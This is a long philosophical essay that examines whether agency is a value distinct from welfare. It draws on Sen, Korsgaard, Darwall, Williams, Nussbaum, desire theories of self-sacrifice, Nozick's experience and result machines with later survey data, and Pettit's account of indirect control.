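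To show that agency and welfare differ in value, Sen needs a case in which something is still missing after everyone's welfare has been counted. The case of Natasha, who is ordered to go out for the evening, comes closer to this. Keleher has a similar case, in which a candidate's armed supporters force a woman to vote for the candidate she already meant to vote for. Keleher thinks the woman's agency suffers even though she cast the vote she wanted. But Keleher also expects her to regret how it happened, and a welfarist can count that regret as a loss of welfare. The judgment that she has lost more than her peace of mind is a strong intuition, which Sen's scheme has room for but does not prove.

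### Sympathy and commitment

The doctor's choice could not have lowered her well-being if people always chose what was best for themselves. Much of traditional economics made this assumption true by definition, because economists inferred a person's preferences from her choices and then treated whatever she preferred as better for her. In his essay "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen argued that they had failed to distinguish two kinds of concern for other people. If someone feels sick at the news that a government tortures its prisoners, she has sympathy; if she feels no worse personally, but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, she has a commitment.

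Sympathy leaves the link between choice and personal welfare intact. If news of torture makes a woman miserable, she will be happier when the torture stops, and an economist can allow for this by letting her welfare depend partly on other people's. Sen writes that commitment, by contrast, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". In the simplest case, she chooses an option that she expects to leave her worse off than another she could have taken.

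He also allows for commitment without sacrifice. The doctor's posting might turn out to be in the mountains, where the air cures her asthma. She still acts from commitment if she would have gone even to a place that was bad for her lungs, because that shows she was not moved by her own advantage. The distinction between agency and welfare therefore holds even when both support the same action.

Sen illustrates the point with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy protests that this is unfair, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first boy says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that he then has nothing to complain about. Sen remarks that the first boy would have lost nothing if sympathy had been his reason for taking the small apple, since he would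 have enjoyed seeing his friend eat the large one. His anger suggests that he would instead have acted from commitment, perhaps to a rule of good manners, whereas he got the small apple only because his friend took the large one.

The philosopher David Crocker, whom Keleher cites, pictures Sen's concepts as three concentric circles. The smallest is a person's standard of living, which includes her nutrition and health. The next is her well-being, which also includes the effects of sympathy, as when news of a peace agreement in a distant country makes her happier without changing her circumstances. The largest is her agency, the only circle that includes goals she pursues even though doing so reduces her well-being.

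Even if the doctor would not have gone without expecting some satisfaction from her work, as an egoist may say, that satisfaction need not make up for her ruined health, and "they need a doctor" is a different reason from "I shall feel good about it". Desire theorists have a reply that is harder to answer. The doctor wanted above all to treat these patients, so on their view she seems to have benefited. This is why self-sacrifice has become a standard test of desire theories.

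Sen can resist this conclusion because he does not identify well-being with getting what one wants or with being happy. *The Standard of Living*, his Tanner Lectures of 1985, describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whose upbringing has taught him to be content. Sen denies that such a man is doing well. He also thinks that people usually desire things because they value them, so desire cannot be what makes those things valuable. These views are reasonable, but they make the argument from commitment depend on which theory of welfare one has already chosen. Someone who rejects Sen's view of well-being can accept everything he says about the doctor's motives and still deny that she made a sacrifice.

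The term "commitment" describes a person's reasons, whether or not they are good ones. Sen uses it very broadly, for influences that range, in a phrase Wells quotes, "from the ill-understood to the well-argued". A fanatic who wrecks his health persecuting his neighbours also acts from commitment. "Rational Fools" therefore supports a conceptual distinction between what a person chooses and what benefits her, but leaves open how much the choosing is worth.

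### The Kantian route

Kantians begin with how a person has to think of herself when she decides what to do. Christine Korsgaard set out this approach in "Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency" (1989), a reply to Derek Parfit. Parfit had argued that a person's identity over time consists only of physical and psychological connections, many of which hold only to a degree. He thought this made the boundaries between lives less important and so gave some support to utilitarians, who care more about the total of benefits than about who gets them. Korsgaard objects that Parfit treats a person as basically a place where experiences occur, so that acting becomes one more thing that happens there.

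Korsgaard asks us to imagine that the two halves of someone's brain disagree about what to do and send conflicting orders to the limbs. The body would get nowhere, so the two halves, which share it, have to settle on a single course of action. Korsgaard thinks our conflicting desires put us all in this position. In her view, we are each one agent because we have to act as one, whatever a scientist may discover about the connections between our mental states.

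Korsgaard therefore distinguishes two standpoints. From the theoretical standpoint, we explain and predict what people do, and the doctor's decision to go abroad may follow from her upbringing and temperament. But the doctor cannot decide by waiting to see what her temperament will produce. From the practical standpoint, she has to regard the choice as hers to make and herself as the author of what she does. Sen's contrast between a doer and a beneficiary is similar, but Korsgaard gives a reason why nobody could stop seeing herself as a doer and see herself only as a beneficiary.

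The contrast between the two standpoints is a stronger argument against hedonism than against other forms of welfarism. Desire theorists and objective list theorists already care about more than experiences. They could accept that a person has to deliberate as the author of her choices and still insist that only her welfare ultimately matters. So the two standpoints alone show that agency and welfare are different concepts, but not that welfarism is false.

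To establish a difference of value, Korsgaard needs a further Kantian step. She argues elsewhere that anyone who acts for reasons must treat their own power of choice as valuable and cannot consistently deny the same value to other people's. This step is much more controversial. David Enoch objected in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) that even if agents cannot avoid certain commitments, we can still ask why it matters to be an agent rather than something very similar without those commitments.

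Stephen Darwall separates the two values more directly, by asking what attitude each calls for. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), he defines a person's welfare as what someone who cares for her should want for her, for her own sake. This definition helps make sense of people who have stopped caring about themselves. A severely depressed man may agree that a holiday would be good for him but see no reason to take one, even though his friends see a reason because they care about him.

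Respect is a different attitude from care. Suppose the doctor's mother correctly believes that going abroad will ruin her daughter's health. Because she cares about her daughter, she should want her to stay. But if she hides her daughter's passport, she wrongs her, even though she acts out of love and is right about the danger. The daughter is an adult with authority over her own life, and respecting her means accepting that authority. A mother may put a toddler to bed against his will, but it would be insulting to do the same to her grown daughter.

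Some welfarists would say instead that we ought to respect adults' choices because meddling usually makes people's lives worse. Darwall argues in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) that this is the wrong kind of reason. If someone is standing on your foot, you might point out that your pain is bad and that he is well placed to end it, or you might simply demand that he get off. The demand rests on your authority to make it and doesn't depend on a calculation of the benefits. A welfarist can still explain why it is useful for people to make such demands and comply with them, but Darwall thinks usefulness could never give anyone the authority to make them.

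If Darwall is right, this is a difference of value, because even perfect concern for someone's welfare would not amount to respect for her. But the value of respect differs somewhat from what Sen measures. We owe the doctor's decision the same respect whether she goes or stays, while her agency achievement depends on how well she succeeds. A friend who lied to her about the dangers so that she would not lose her nerve might help her achieve what she most cares about, but he would fail to respect her. Distinguishing respect from concern for welfare is still compatible with thinking that choosing contributes to a person's welfare. Darwall himself thinks that the best life for someone consists largely of activities in which she appreciates things of real worth, which requires a good deal of agency.

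### Williams on integrity

Bernard Williams criticized Kant as well as the utilitarians, but he too thought the utilitarians had overlooked the agent. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he describes George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples, who will pursue the work with much greater zeal. A utilitarian would easily conclude that George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the laboratory will produce fewer weapons.

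Williams thinks this answer is wrong, and he objects even more to the reasoning behind it. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the things his life is about. The utilitarian treats it as one entry in a calculation whose result depends mostly on what other people will do, and asks George to set it aside whenever the total goes against it. Williams says this attacks George's integrity, by which he means the close relation between a person's actions and his deepest convictions.

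Williams thinks it is not enough for a utilitarian to count George's misery in the laboratory as a reason against his taking the job. If George ought to take the job, his misery is an unfortunate reaction that he would be better off without, like a fear of spiders. To see his moral feelings this way, he would have to regard them as things that merely happen to him. Williams and Korsgaard have different views of Kant, but both object to treating a person's relation to her own convictions as a matter of having certain experiences.

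Peter Railton gave the utilitarians a better defence in "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984). He argued that someone who wants the best results might do well to form deep attachments and not calculate on every occasion, because people who calculate constantly make poor friends and probably do less good. This answers the charge that utilitarians must always stay detached from their own commitments. But it still makes the worth of George's convictions depend on whether having them produces the best results overall, which Williams denies.

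Williams also made up a case in which he thinks the utilitarian is probably right. Jim, a botanist, comes upon a captain who is about to execute twenty villagers but offers to let nineteen of them go if Jim will shoot the other one. Williams says that Jim's integrity counts, and that it makes a difference to Jim that he himself would be doing the killing, but not that integrity settles the matter. So he argues that agency matters separately from welfare, without claiming that it always outweighs welfare.

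His argument is also a problem for simply adding agency to the list of things to maximise. George does not refuse the job in order to increase the amount of integrity in the world, and he might still refuse if taking it allowed two other chemists to keep to their principles. Sen partly recognised this difficulty, and in "Rights and Agency" (1982) he allowed a person's evaluation of an outcome to depend on her own part in it, so that Jim may regard a death at his own hands as worse than a bystander would. This lets Sen take results into account while giving agents a special relation to what they do.

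### Nussbaum's objection

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, values agency as highly as he does but thinks his distinction between well-being and agency is unnecessary. Keleher quotes two reasons from a book Nussbaum published in 2000. Nussbaum doubts that the distinction makes anything clearer than the simpler one between capabilities and functionings does. She also fears that readers who associate "well-being" with utilitarianism will take it for a passive state of satisfaction and assume that only agency involves activity. Wells reports that by 2011 she was calling the distinction obscure and a "vestige of utilitarianism" in Sen's work.

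In Keleher's reconstruction, Nussbaum can express everything important in Sen's scheme with her two terms, capability and functioning. Agency freedom becomes part of capability, because someone who is able to be well nourished can decide whether to eat or fast. Agency achievements become the functionings that a person chooses for herself and freely achieves, which include fasting but not involuntary starvation.

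Crocker suspects that the disagreement goes deeper. Nussbaum wants constitutions to guarantee a list of central capabilities she has drawn up, while Sen leaves it to communities to decide through public discussion which capabilities matter. Crocker concludes that Nussbaum leaves people little to do except fill in the details of a philosopher's ideal. Keleher answers that Nussbaum presents the list as a proposal and has revised it after years of discussion across cultures. The list also guarantees only the opportunity to do the things on it, which people may decline. Keleher takes this to show that Sen and Nussbaum agree at the foundations, since both want people to act as agents and to have more valuable options.

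Keleher makes a good case that Nussbaum does not undervalue agency. But that is agreement with Sen about agency's value, and Nussbaum's complaint was that the distinction adds nothing to our concepts. On that point, Keleher's summary of Nussbaum's position helps Sen, because it says that capabilities and functionings cover a person's goals "including, but not limited to" her own well-being. The doctor's work abroad is a freely chosen functioning, and the comfortable life she could have had at home would also have been a freely chosen functioning. If Nussbaum wants to add that life at home would have been good for the doctor's health and comfort, while the work abroad harmed both, she has to draw Sen's distinction in other words, by sorting functionings by whether they benefit the person as well as by whether the person chose them.

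Nussbaum's worry about the labels is more persuasive. Wells notes that some philosophers have read Sen as saying that people become capable of agency only after they achieve well-being, a reading that is hard to reconcile with Gandhi's fast. Wells attributes the mistake to readers who expect two sharply defined concepts, where Sen offers two overlapping aspects. Keleher replies that technical terms always need explaining. Both replies are fair, but a reader who has to keep remembering that "well-being" includes both freedom and activity may sympathise with Nussbaum.

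How much the distinction matters also depends on who is considering it. A government can guarantee health care and freedom of movement without knowing whether the doctor is better off abroad, so Nussbaum can draft her constitutional principles without answering that question. The doctor's mother cannot avoid it, because she wants her daughter to be well and also to succeed in what she has set out to do.

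## Whether agency is itself a part of welfare

The doctor's mother seems to want two things for her daughter, good health and success in the work she has chosen. A welfarist may reply that she wants only one thing, her daughter's welfare. If it is good for the daughter to run her own life and achieve her goals, then doing so is part of her welfare, and anyone who wants her to be well already wants this for her.

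### The case for a single standard

Spelled out, the welfarist's argument runs as follows:

1. A person's welfare consists of everything that is good for her in itself, as opposed to useful for getting something else.
2. Deciding for herself and achieving her aims are good for her in themselves.
3. So when she loses either of them, she loses some welfare.
4. Agency matters only because it is good for the person who has it.
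5. So once a full account of her welfare includes the loss, a second standard has nothing left to record.

The case of Sen's doctor is compatible with agency being part of welfare. Her agency achievement rises while her well-being falls, but she may be gaining one ingredient of a good life and losing more of the others. Similarly, a man who changes his diet may eat more protein and fewer calories, even though protein supplies some of the calories.

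The first premise is close to a definition. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon observes in a Tanner lecture that well-being has a role in a person's own thinking, in the thinking of anyone who wants to benefit her, and in moral argument, and that most people treat the first role as primary. If well-being is what a person has reason to want for herself, it must include everything that is good for her. The dispute is therefore about premises 2 and 4. Premise 4 is easy to miss because it sounds like a restatement of premise 2, but a person can accept premise 2 and reject premise 4. A family home is part of its owner's wealth, yet a full statement of his wealth leaves out most of what the home means to him. Similarly, someone could agree that it is good for the doctor to run her own life and also hold, with Darwall, that the doctor's mother must respect her decisions whether or not they are good for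 her.

### A wish to decide, and an item on a list

Desire theorists can easily support premise 2, since a system that picks Jill's job frustrates any wish she had to pick it herself. A classmate who would be relieved to have the matter settled loses nothing. Jill's wish is frustrated even if she never finds out, for example because she believes she chose freely from a long list when the system had already fixed the result. *The Elements of Well-Being* notes that a person can feel satisfied with his life while deluded about whether he has good friends or has created anything of value. For desire theorists, what matters is whether his desires for these things are actually fulfilled, and they can say the same about Jill's desire to choose her own job.

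James Griffin made a stronger claim in *Well-Being* (1986). He wrote that even if he constantly made a mess of his life and someone else could do better by taking charge, he would not let them. He thought deciding for oneself is part of what makes an existence human, and he listed it among the things that make a life good for the person living it, along with accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. A person can have either autonomy or accomplishment without the other. A man who becomes a surgeon because his father insisted may accomplish a great deal, while Jill might choose engineering for herself and never build anything worth having. A system that finds her the right post reduces her autonomy but may well increase her accomplishment.

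Griffin's refusal has two possible explanations. He might think that his life would go better if he ran it himself, even badly. Or he might think that nobody else has a right to run it, because it is his. Only the first thought supports putting autonomy on a list of welfare goods. The second is a claim about authority, and a person could make it while admitting that she would be better off if someone else ran her life. Most people who share Griffin's reaction probably have both thoughts, so the reaction alone is weak evidence for premise 2.

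### Choosing as exercise

John Stuart Mill argued that choosing benefits the chooser. The third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being", gives three objections to living by custom. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, the custom may not suit a particular person's circumstances or character. And even if the custom is good and does suit him, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of his distinctively human qualities.

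A good enough adviser would overcome the first two objections. If the system that places Jill draws on thousands of careers and on detailed knowledge of her character, its advice rests on wide experience and suits her. That leaves Mill's last objection, that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they choose, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who lets the world plan his life "has no need of any other faculty than the ape-like one of imitation", while someone who plans his own must observe, foresee, decide and then have the firmness to carry on.

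Mill was a hedonist, but he gives individuality intrinsic worth. He also calls it a principal ingredient of human happiness, and the natural way to reconcile these views is that he thought happiness has parts and self-development is one of them. His next point fits hedonism less well. He grants that a man might follow a good path and stay out of harm's way without using his judgment, but asks what would be his "comparative worth as a human being". He adds that if automatons in human form could build houses, fight battles and try cases, exchanging even the stunted people of his own time for them would be a considerable loss.

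A person's worth as a human being is not obviously the same as how well off he is. We may admire a man who developed his faculties through a hard life without thinking he was lucky to have lived it. Mill partly connects the two by saying that a person who develops his individuality becomes more valuable to himself as well as to others. But his comparison with muscles limits what he can conclude, because people can stay fit without carrying their own furniture upstairs, provided they get exercise somewhere. If Jill decides where to live, whom to marry and how to run her projects, she will use her judgment enough that losing one decision will do her faculties little harm. Mill's argument supports a life with many real decisions in it, but gives no special importance to any particular one.

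### Endorsement and the challenge model

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin treats agency as more than just one ingredient of a good life. His Tanner Lectures, "Foundations of Liberal Equality" (1990), contrast two models of such a life. On the impact model, a life's value lies in its consequences for the rest of the world, so a scientist's life is good because of the disease she cured. On the challenge model, living is itself a performance that demands skill. Dworkin points out that we admire an elegant dive even though it leaves nothing behind, and he thinks a life can have the same kind of value.

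The two models lead to different judgments when someone else does the work. If a colleague secretly made the scientist's discovery and arranged for it to come about through her, the cure would be just as good for the world, but she would have met no challenge. Jill's case is less clear, because nobody chooses all the circumstances they have to respond to, and an assigned post can be a challenge that she meets brilliantly. Dworkin also held that a life goes worse when a person cannot face the right challenge, as in an unjust society, so he could still object to an unjust assignment.

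Dworkin added a further condition, endorsement. On what he called the additive view, a good thing improves a person's life even if she sees no value in it, and her endorsement only increases the benefit. On the constitutive view, which he preferred, nothing improves her life unless she endorses it. This is a powerful argument against paternalism, because an official who forces someone to pray does not improve her life if she thinks prayer is worthless. Drilling her until she approves would not meet the condition either, because Dworkin held that endorsement does not count if the method of securing it weakened her ability to reflect on the change.

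The constitutive view seems too strong in some cases. A woman with very low self-esteem may be convinced that her paintings are worthless and that her friends are only being polite. It would be odd to conclude that her talent and friendships do nothing for her life until she changes her mind. In another respect the endorsement condition is rather weak. It gives Jill a veto over what counts as a benefit to her, but does not require that she chose it. If the system places her in hydrology, and after two years of honest reflection she thinks it an excellent way to spend her life, she satisfies the condition completely.

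### The problem of self-sacrifice

Desire theorists can bring all of a person's agency into welfare by counting everything she aims at, but this makes self-sacrifice hard to explain. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, objected that if a person's self-interest is whatever she would most want to do with full information, nobody could ever knowingly sacrifice herself. An act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed, and worse for the agent than something else she could have done. But a voluntary act, Overvold argued, is what the agent most wants to do, so if she is also informed, the act is in her interest on this view.

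Overvold's example is a father who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons graduate and have happy lives. In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) adds that the father knew he would otherwise have had a long and satisfying life, with some spells of guilt that he would have got over. Almost anyone would say that he gave up a good life for his sons, but the theory Overvold attacks implies that he did what was best for himself.

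Overvold proposed that a person's welfare depends only on desires for things that could not come about unless that person existed at the time. This excludes the father's desire that his sons be educated, because they could finish college after his death, and so the theory allows that he can sacrifice himself. The doctor's desire that an epidemic end does not count either, since it could end without her, but her desire to treat the patients herself does. The restricted theory therefore includes her own activity in her welfare but excludes many of its results.

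But the boundary is hard to defend. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell 2023) considers someone who spends a lot on a bike for a friend she wants to help learn to ride. Her desire to help is partly about herself, but fulfilling it doesn't seem to benefit her as much as fulfilling an equally strong desire for something of her own. Such restrictions also exclude a fan's desire that her team win, though her evening surely goes better when it does. Richard Brandt, who had once held the view that Overvold attacked, also found the restriction counterintuitive. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991), he rejected desire theories altogether, partly because we don't think an event is worthwhile if the person doesn't like it when it happens.

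Another possibility is to count only some desires. In later work, Heathwood distinguished desire in a thin sense, which covers anything that motivates a person, from genuine attraction, which involves enthusiasm or appeal. He argued that only attraction matters for welfare. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade without finding the prospect at all appealing would then not benefit from doing what he wanted. Mariqueo-Russell replies that a parent may feel real enthusiasm for a sacrifice that saves her children. Some philosophers instead deny that every voluntary act comes from a desire, since moral belief may be enough to move people. This view is close to Sen's idea of commitment, but it does not account for the many people who sacrifice themselves out of love.

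Heathwood's 2011 paper excludes no desires but counts them differently. The theory Overvold attacked ranks a person's possible lives by which she now prefers. Heathwood adds up the satisfactions and frustrations each life would contain, weighted by strength, and ranks the lives by the balance. On this account, the father made a sacrifice because he satisfied one very strong desire but gave up the satisfaction of several decades of others. Mariqueo-Russell thinks this leaves some cases unexplained, and suggests that people may also act on a weaker altruistic desire and so frustrate stronger ones.

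Heathwood's method handles the case of the father better than the restrictions do, but it makes agency only a modest part of welfare. Jill's wish to choose her job counts as one frustrated desire, perhaps a strong one, against all the desires that thirty years in hydrology would satisfy. That one desire could outweigh the others only if she kept wanting strongly, for years, to have made the decision herself.

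### The person and her life

Kagan, in *Me and My Life* (1994), argues that philosophers have confused a person's being well off with her life's going well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* retells his example of a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In a second version, his life feels the same to him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people judge the second life worse. Kagan argued in *The Limits of Well-Being* (1992) that nothing can benefit a person unless it makes a difference in her, and not merely in her relations to other things. Since the deception makes no difference in the businessman, his life may go worse without him being worse off.

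This distinction would divide agency into two parts. When Jill weighs up careers, the deliberation takes place in her and may change her, so it can benefit her. Whether her decision settles the outcome depends on facts outside her. In Wall's example, a person deliberates carefully and picks the only option she ever had. Until she learns the truth, she is just like someone with a real choice, and on Kagan's view she is equally well off. If Kagan is right, losing control over an outcome can be a loss that no account of welfare includes, and premise 2 fails for that part of agency.

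David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* treats both how a person is doing at a moment and how good a life he has as judgments about welfare, and draws no such line. Jennifer Hawkins's *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* accepts that some claims about the value of a life are not about what is good for the person, but offers a different test. What is good for someone guides her own self-interested reasoning and the reasoning of anyone who wants to benefit her. Kagan's restriction looks too narrow by that test, because a friend who cared about the businessman would want his wife really to love him, and would want it for his sake, even if he could never tell the difference.

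### Machines that live for us

Nozick's experience machine tests whether anything besides experience matters to us, but it doesn't isolate agency, because someone in the tank loses contact with the world as well as doing and choosing nothing. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, therefore added further machines. A transformation machine would turn a person into any sort of person she wanted to be, as long as she remained herself. This answers the objection that someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind, but Nozick thinks nobody would use it and then plug straight into the experience machine. Perhaps people also want to make a difference in the world, so he imagines a result machine, which produces in the world any result its user would have produced and adds her contribution to any joint activity.

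The result machine is a better test of agency because its results are real. If the doctor owns one, the patients she would have cured recover exactly as they would have under her care, but she never leaves home. Nozick is most disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us, and he suggests that we want to do the living ourselves, in contact with reality. In 1989 he added that we also want our own free choosing to be real.

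His reaction is more convincing for some activities than for others. Hardly anyone regrets that a washing machine produces their clean shirts. A novelist who used the result machine would get her book but miss what most novelists want from writing one. The doctor would seem selfish if she refused to use the machine and left her patients ill because she wanted to cure them herself, but calling her selfish concedes that she would lose something of her own by using it. A hedonist will say that she would lose only the enjoyment of her work. Nozick could reply by adding the experience machine, so that she enjoys the illusion of treating patients while the result machine cures them. If she would still be missing something, it is neither the experience nor the result, and this is perhaps the best support for premise 2.

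### What the surveys found

Since 2010, several philosophers have tested whether other people react to the experience machine as Nozick did. Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to plug in because they dislike leaving the life they have. He reversed the story and asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now unplug. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were in a maximum security prison, and another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had about two dozen students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results. In his chapter *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), De Brigard still reads the reversed scenario as evidence of cognitive bias.

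His design is also biased, because the machine is now the familiar option. Basil Smith also objected that people might reasonably want to keep the friends and surroundings they would lose by unplugging. Dan Weijers tried to remove the problem in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He asked what would be best for a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine.

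*Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences without cutting the person off from the world. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) returned to Boris and made the two lives equally happy.

| Study | The choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 people | Plug into Nozick's original machine | 16% |
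| Weijers, 82 people | A much more enjoyable machine life for Boris | 54.5% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, real life in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Experience pill | 53% |
| Rowland, 81 people | An equally happy machine life for Boris | 10% |

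The status quo explains only part of the gap between Weijers's two results. In intermediate versions that he tested, removing irrelevant features of the story made a difference of about 16 percentage points, and asking about a stranger instead of oneself made a difference of about 12. That leaves roughly 10 points for Boris's divided past. About a third of those who rejected Nozick's machine in Weijers's study misread the original story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down, which the story had ruled out. Philosophers did no better in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, which found mistakes of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

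These results undermine the use of Nozick's story as a quick refutation of hedonism, but they do not show that hedonism is true. As Rowland points out, a person may think that reality is good for Boris and still advise him to take the machine, because so much extra pleasure outweighs that good. That would explain why almost everyone preferred reality once the pleasure was equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. The criticism is fair, but Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality indicated that it made no difference.

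A more serious difficulty is what Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the *Freebie Problem*. When two lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one means giving up no pleasure, so even someone who is nearly sure that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it, in case reality matters too. Rowland's result therefore shows only that people give reality some weight, possibly very little.

None of these surveys used the result machine, so they provide little evidence about agency on its own. Weijers and Rowland told people that life in the machine still feels like making autonomous decisions, although the person doesn't really do anything. Someone who chose reality for Boris may have wanted him to act, or only to have real friends. The pill comes closer to separating the two, since a person who takes it can still act in the real world. More people accepted the pill than the machine, but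 a pill also sounds more familiar and less frightening than a tank.

### What a trade would have to show

If agency is a part of welfare, a person can give some of it up for other goods without any special justification. An official could place Jill in hydrology when the better job makes up for the lost choice, just as a physician prescribes a drug when its benefits outweigh its side effects. The rate of exchange need not be constant. Griffin thought that enough of one good can outrank any further amount of another, so he could say that no rise in salary compensates for having someone else run one's whole life. Dworkin's condition also rules out some trades, because if Jill never comes to endorse hydrology, the official has taken her choice and given her nothing in return. A utilitarian could also take a choice away from Jill because others gain more than she loses.

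If agency is separate from welfare, Jill's gain is not enough to justify deciding for her. A stranger cannot justify taking someone's car by leaving a better one in the drive. The official would need another kind of reason, such as Jill's consent, her inability to decide at the moment, or serious harm her choice would do to others.

A government can avoid some of these trades by distributing means instead of welfare. Clayton (2002), in *Liberal Equality and Ethics*, explains that Dworkin's theory of justice requires equal shares of resources such as wealth and land, and uses a fair hypothetical insurance scheme to set compensation for personal disadvantages. Jill would receive her share and decide for herself what to do with it. But an official who has to fill posts cannot avoid the question this way.

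Someone who accepts premise 2 and rejects premise 4 will count the loss of choice when judging how well off Jill would be in hydrology, and will then ask whether anyone else was entitled to decide for her. If she would be better off but nobody was entitled to decide for her, the official should offer her the post and leave her free to turn it down.

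## Getting what one would have chosen without choosing it

In "Liberty and Social Choice" (1983), Sen describes an unconscious patient whose doctors know that he would refuse a treatment. They think he is less likely to recover without it, but they follow his wishes and withhold it. The patient decides nothing at the time and may never learn what happened, yet Sen thinks the doctors have served the patient's liberty. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, quotes Sen's conclusion: "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate."

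### Direct and indirect control

A person has direct control over an outcome when her own act of choosing determines it. She has indirect control when someone or something else acts, but what she would choose determines the outcome. A conscious patient who refuses treatment has direct control, while Sen's unconscious patient has only indirect control. In Sen's other example, police who keep the streets safe serve his liberty because he does not want to be mugged, even though they exercise the control.

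Almost anyone would choose differently if she knew more or had other values, so it matters which imagined choice counts. Pettit assumes that it must express how the person is actually disposed to choose. Doctors who treat a patient because they think he would agree if he understood medicine as they do are following the wishes of a hypothetical patient rather than his own. Similarly, a system that puts Jill in hydrology because she would want it if she were fully informed may do her good, but it does not give her indirect control.

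Sen came to this subject through a theorem he published in 1970, the liberal paradox. It concerns rules that turn individual preferences into a consistent social ranking. Sen proved that no such rule can do all of the following:

1. work for every possible combination of preferences;
2. rank one outcome above another whenever everybody prefers it;
3. give at least two people the last word on something within their own personal sphere.

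In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. The prude is entitled to decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. The neighbour is likewise entitled to decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so the neighbour reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it, so the ranking is circular.

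The theorem compares what happens with what each man would have chosen, regardless of who chooses. Robert Nozick and others objected that this misdescribes liberty, which they thought was the ability to make certain choices oneself. Sen replied that the theorem holds on either understanding of liberty, and he used the case of the patient to defend his own. In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, the economist Robert Sugden argues that Sen's defence does not work.

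### Cohen's two objections

The philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed with Sen that egalitarians should look at what goods do for people, and not only at how many goods they own or how much utility they get. But in *Equality of What?* he argued that the word "capability" covers only part of what goods do. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, gives his examples. Food nourishes a baby, which is more than giving it pleasure, though the baby exercises no capability. An adult can get nourishment from a drip, or stay healthy because there is no malaria where he lives. Cohen complained that Sen's language makes the good life "athletic", as if people had to get everything through their own activity. He traced this to Marx's view that people fulfil their potential by being active.

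Cohen's second objection, in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), was that Sen also uses the word "freedom" too broadly. When someone exercises freedom successfully, the world conforms to her will because she makes it conform. Cohen accused Sen of finding freedom where a person gets what she wants without bringing it about. If the wind changes and blows a neighbour's smoke away from my garden, I have what I wanted, but I had no control over it.

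Begon presents the two objections as a dilemma. If freedom requires control, Sen seems to leave out the cases of the baby and the drip, but if it doesn't, any satisfied wish seems to count as freedom. Sen answered the first objection by saying that "athleticism was never intended", and that other people's choices can greatly help a person to live as she would like. But this answer makes the second objection more pressing, because he must then explain how such help differs from a change in the wind.

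### What makes a preference decisive

Pettit answers that freedom requires a decisive preference, which need not involve an act of choice. A decisive preference settles the outcome because it is the person's own, whatever that person prefers and whether or not others are well disposed towards them.

Suppose the hospital had run out of the treatment that the patient would have refused. He would have gone without it, as he preferred, but he would also have gone without it if he had wanted it, so his preference had no effect. Pettit adds that even routinely satisfying a person's preferences is not enough, because coincidences can recur. Pettit requires a robust connection between what the person prefers and what happens. The people who maintain that connection can have almost any motive. They may be following past instructions, or guessing at the person's wishes because she will dismiss them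 if they guess badly.

The police can meet this condition too. Pettit assumes that they prevent street crime because citizens generally want them to, and that citizens would force them to change if they stopped. If so, Sen's safety is not an accident. But Pettit doesn't claim that every case Sen called indirect freedom meets the condition. He accepts the principle behind Cohen's second objection, that satisfaction alone is not freedom, and doesn't try to defend Sen against the charge that he sometimes forgot it.

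The preference must also decide the outcome whatever its content. If a man gets A when he wants A, but would not get B if he wanted B, he is not free with respect to A and B. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by coming to like prison. Economists who ignore rejected options, as Sen complains they do, overlook the fact that a consumer left with only her favourite bundle gets what she wants only if she wants that bundle.

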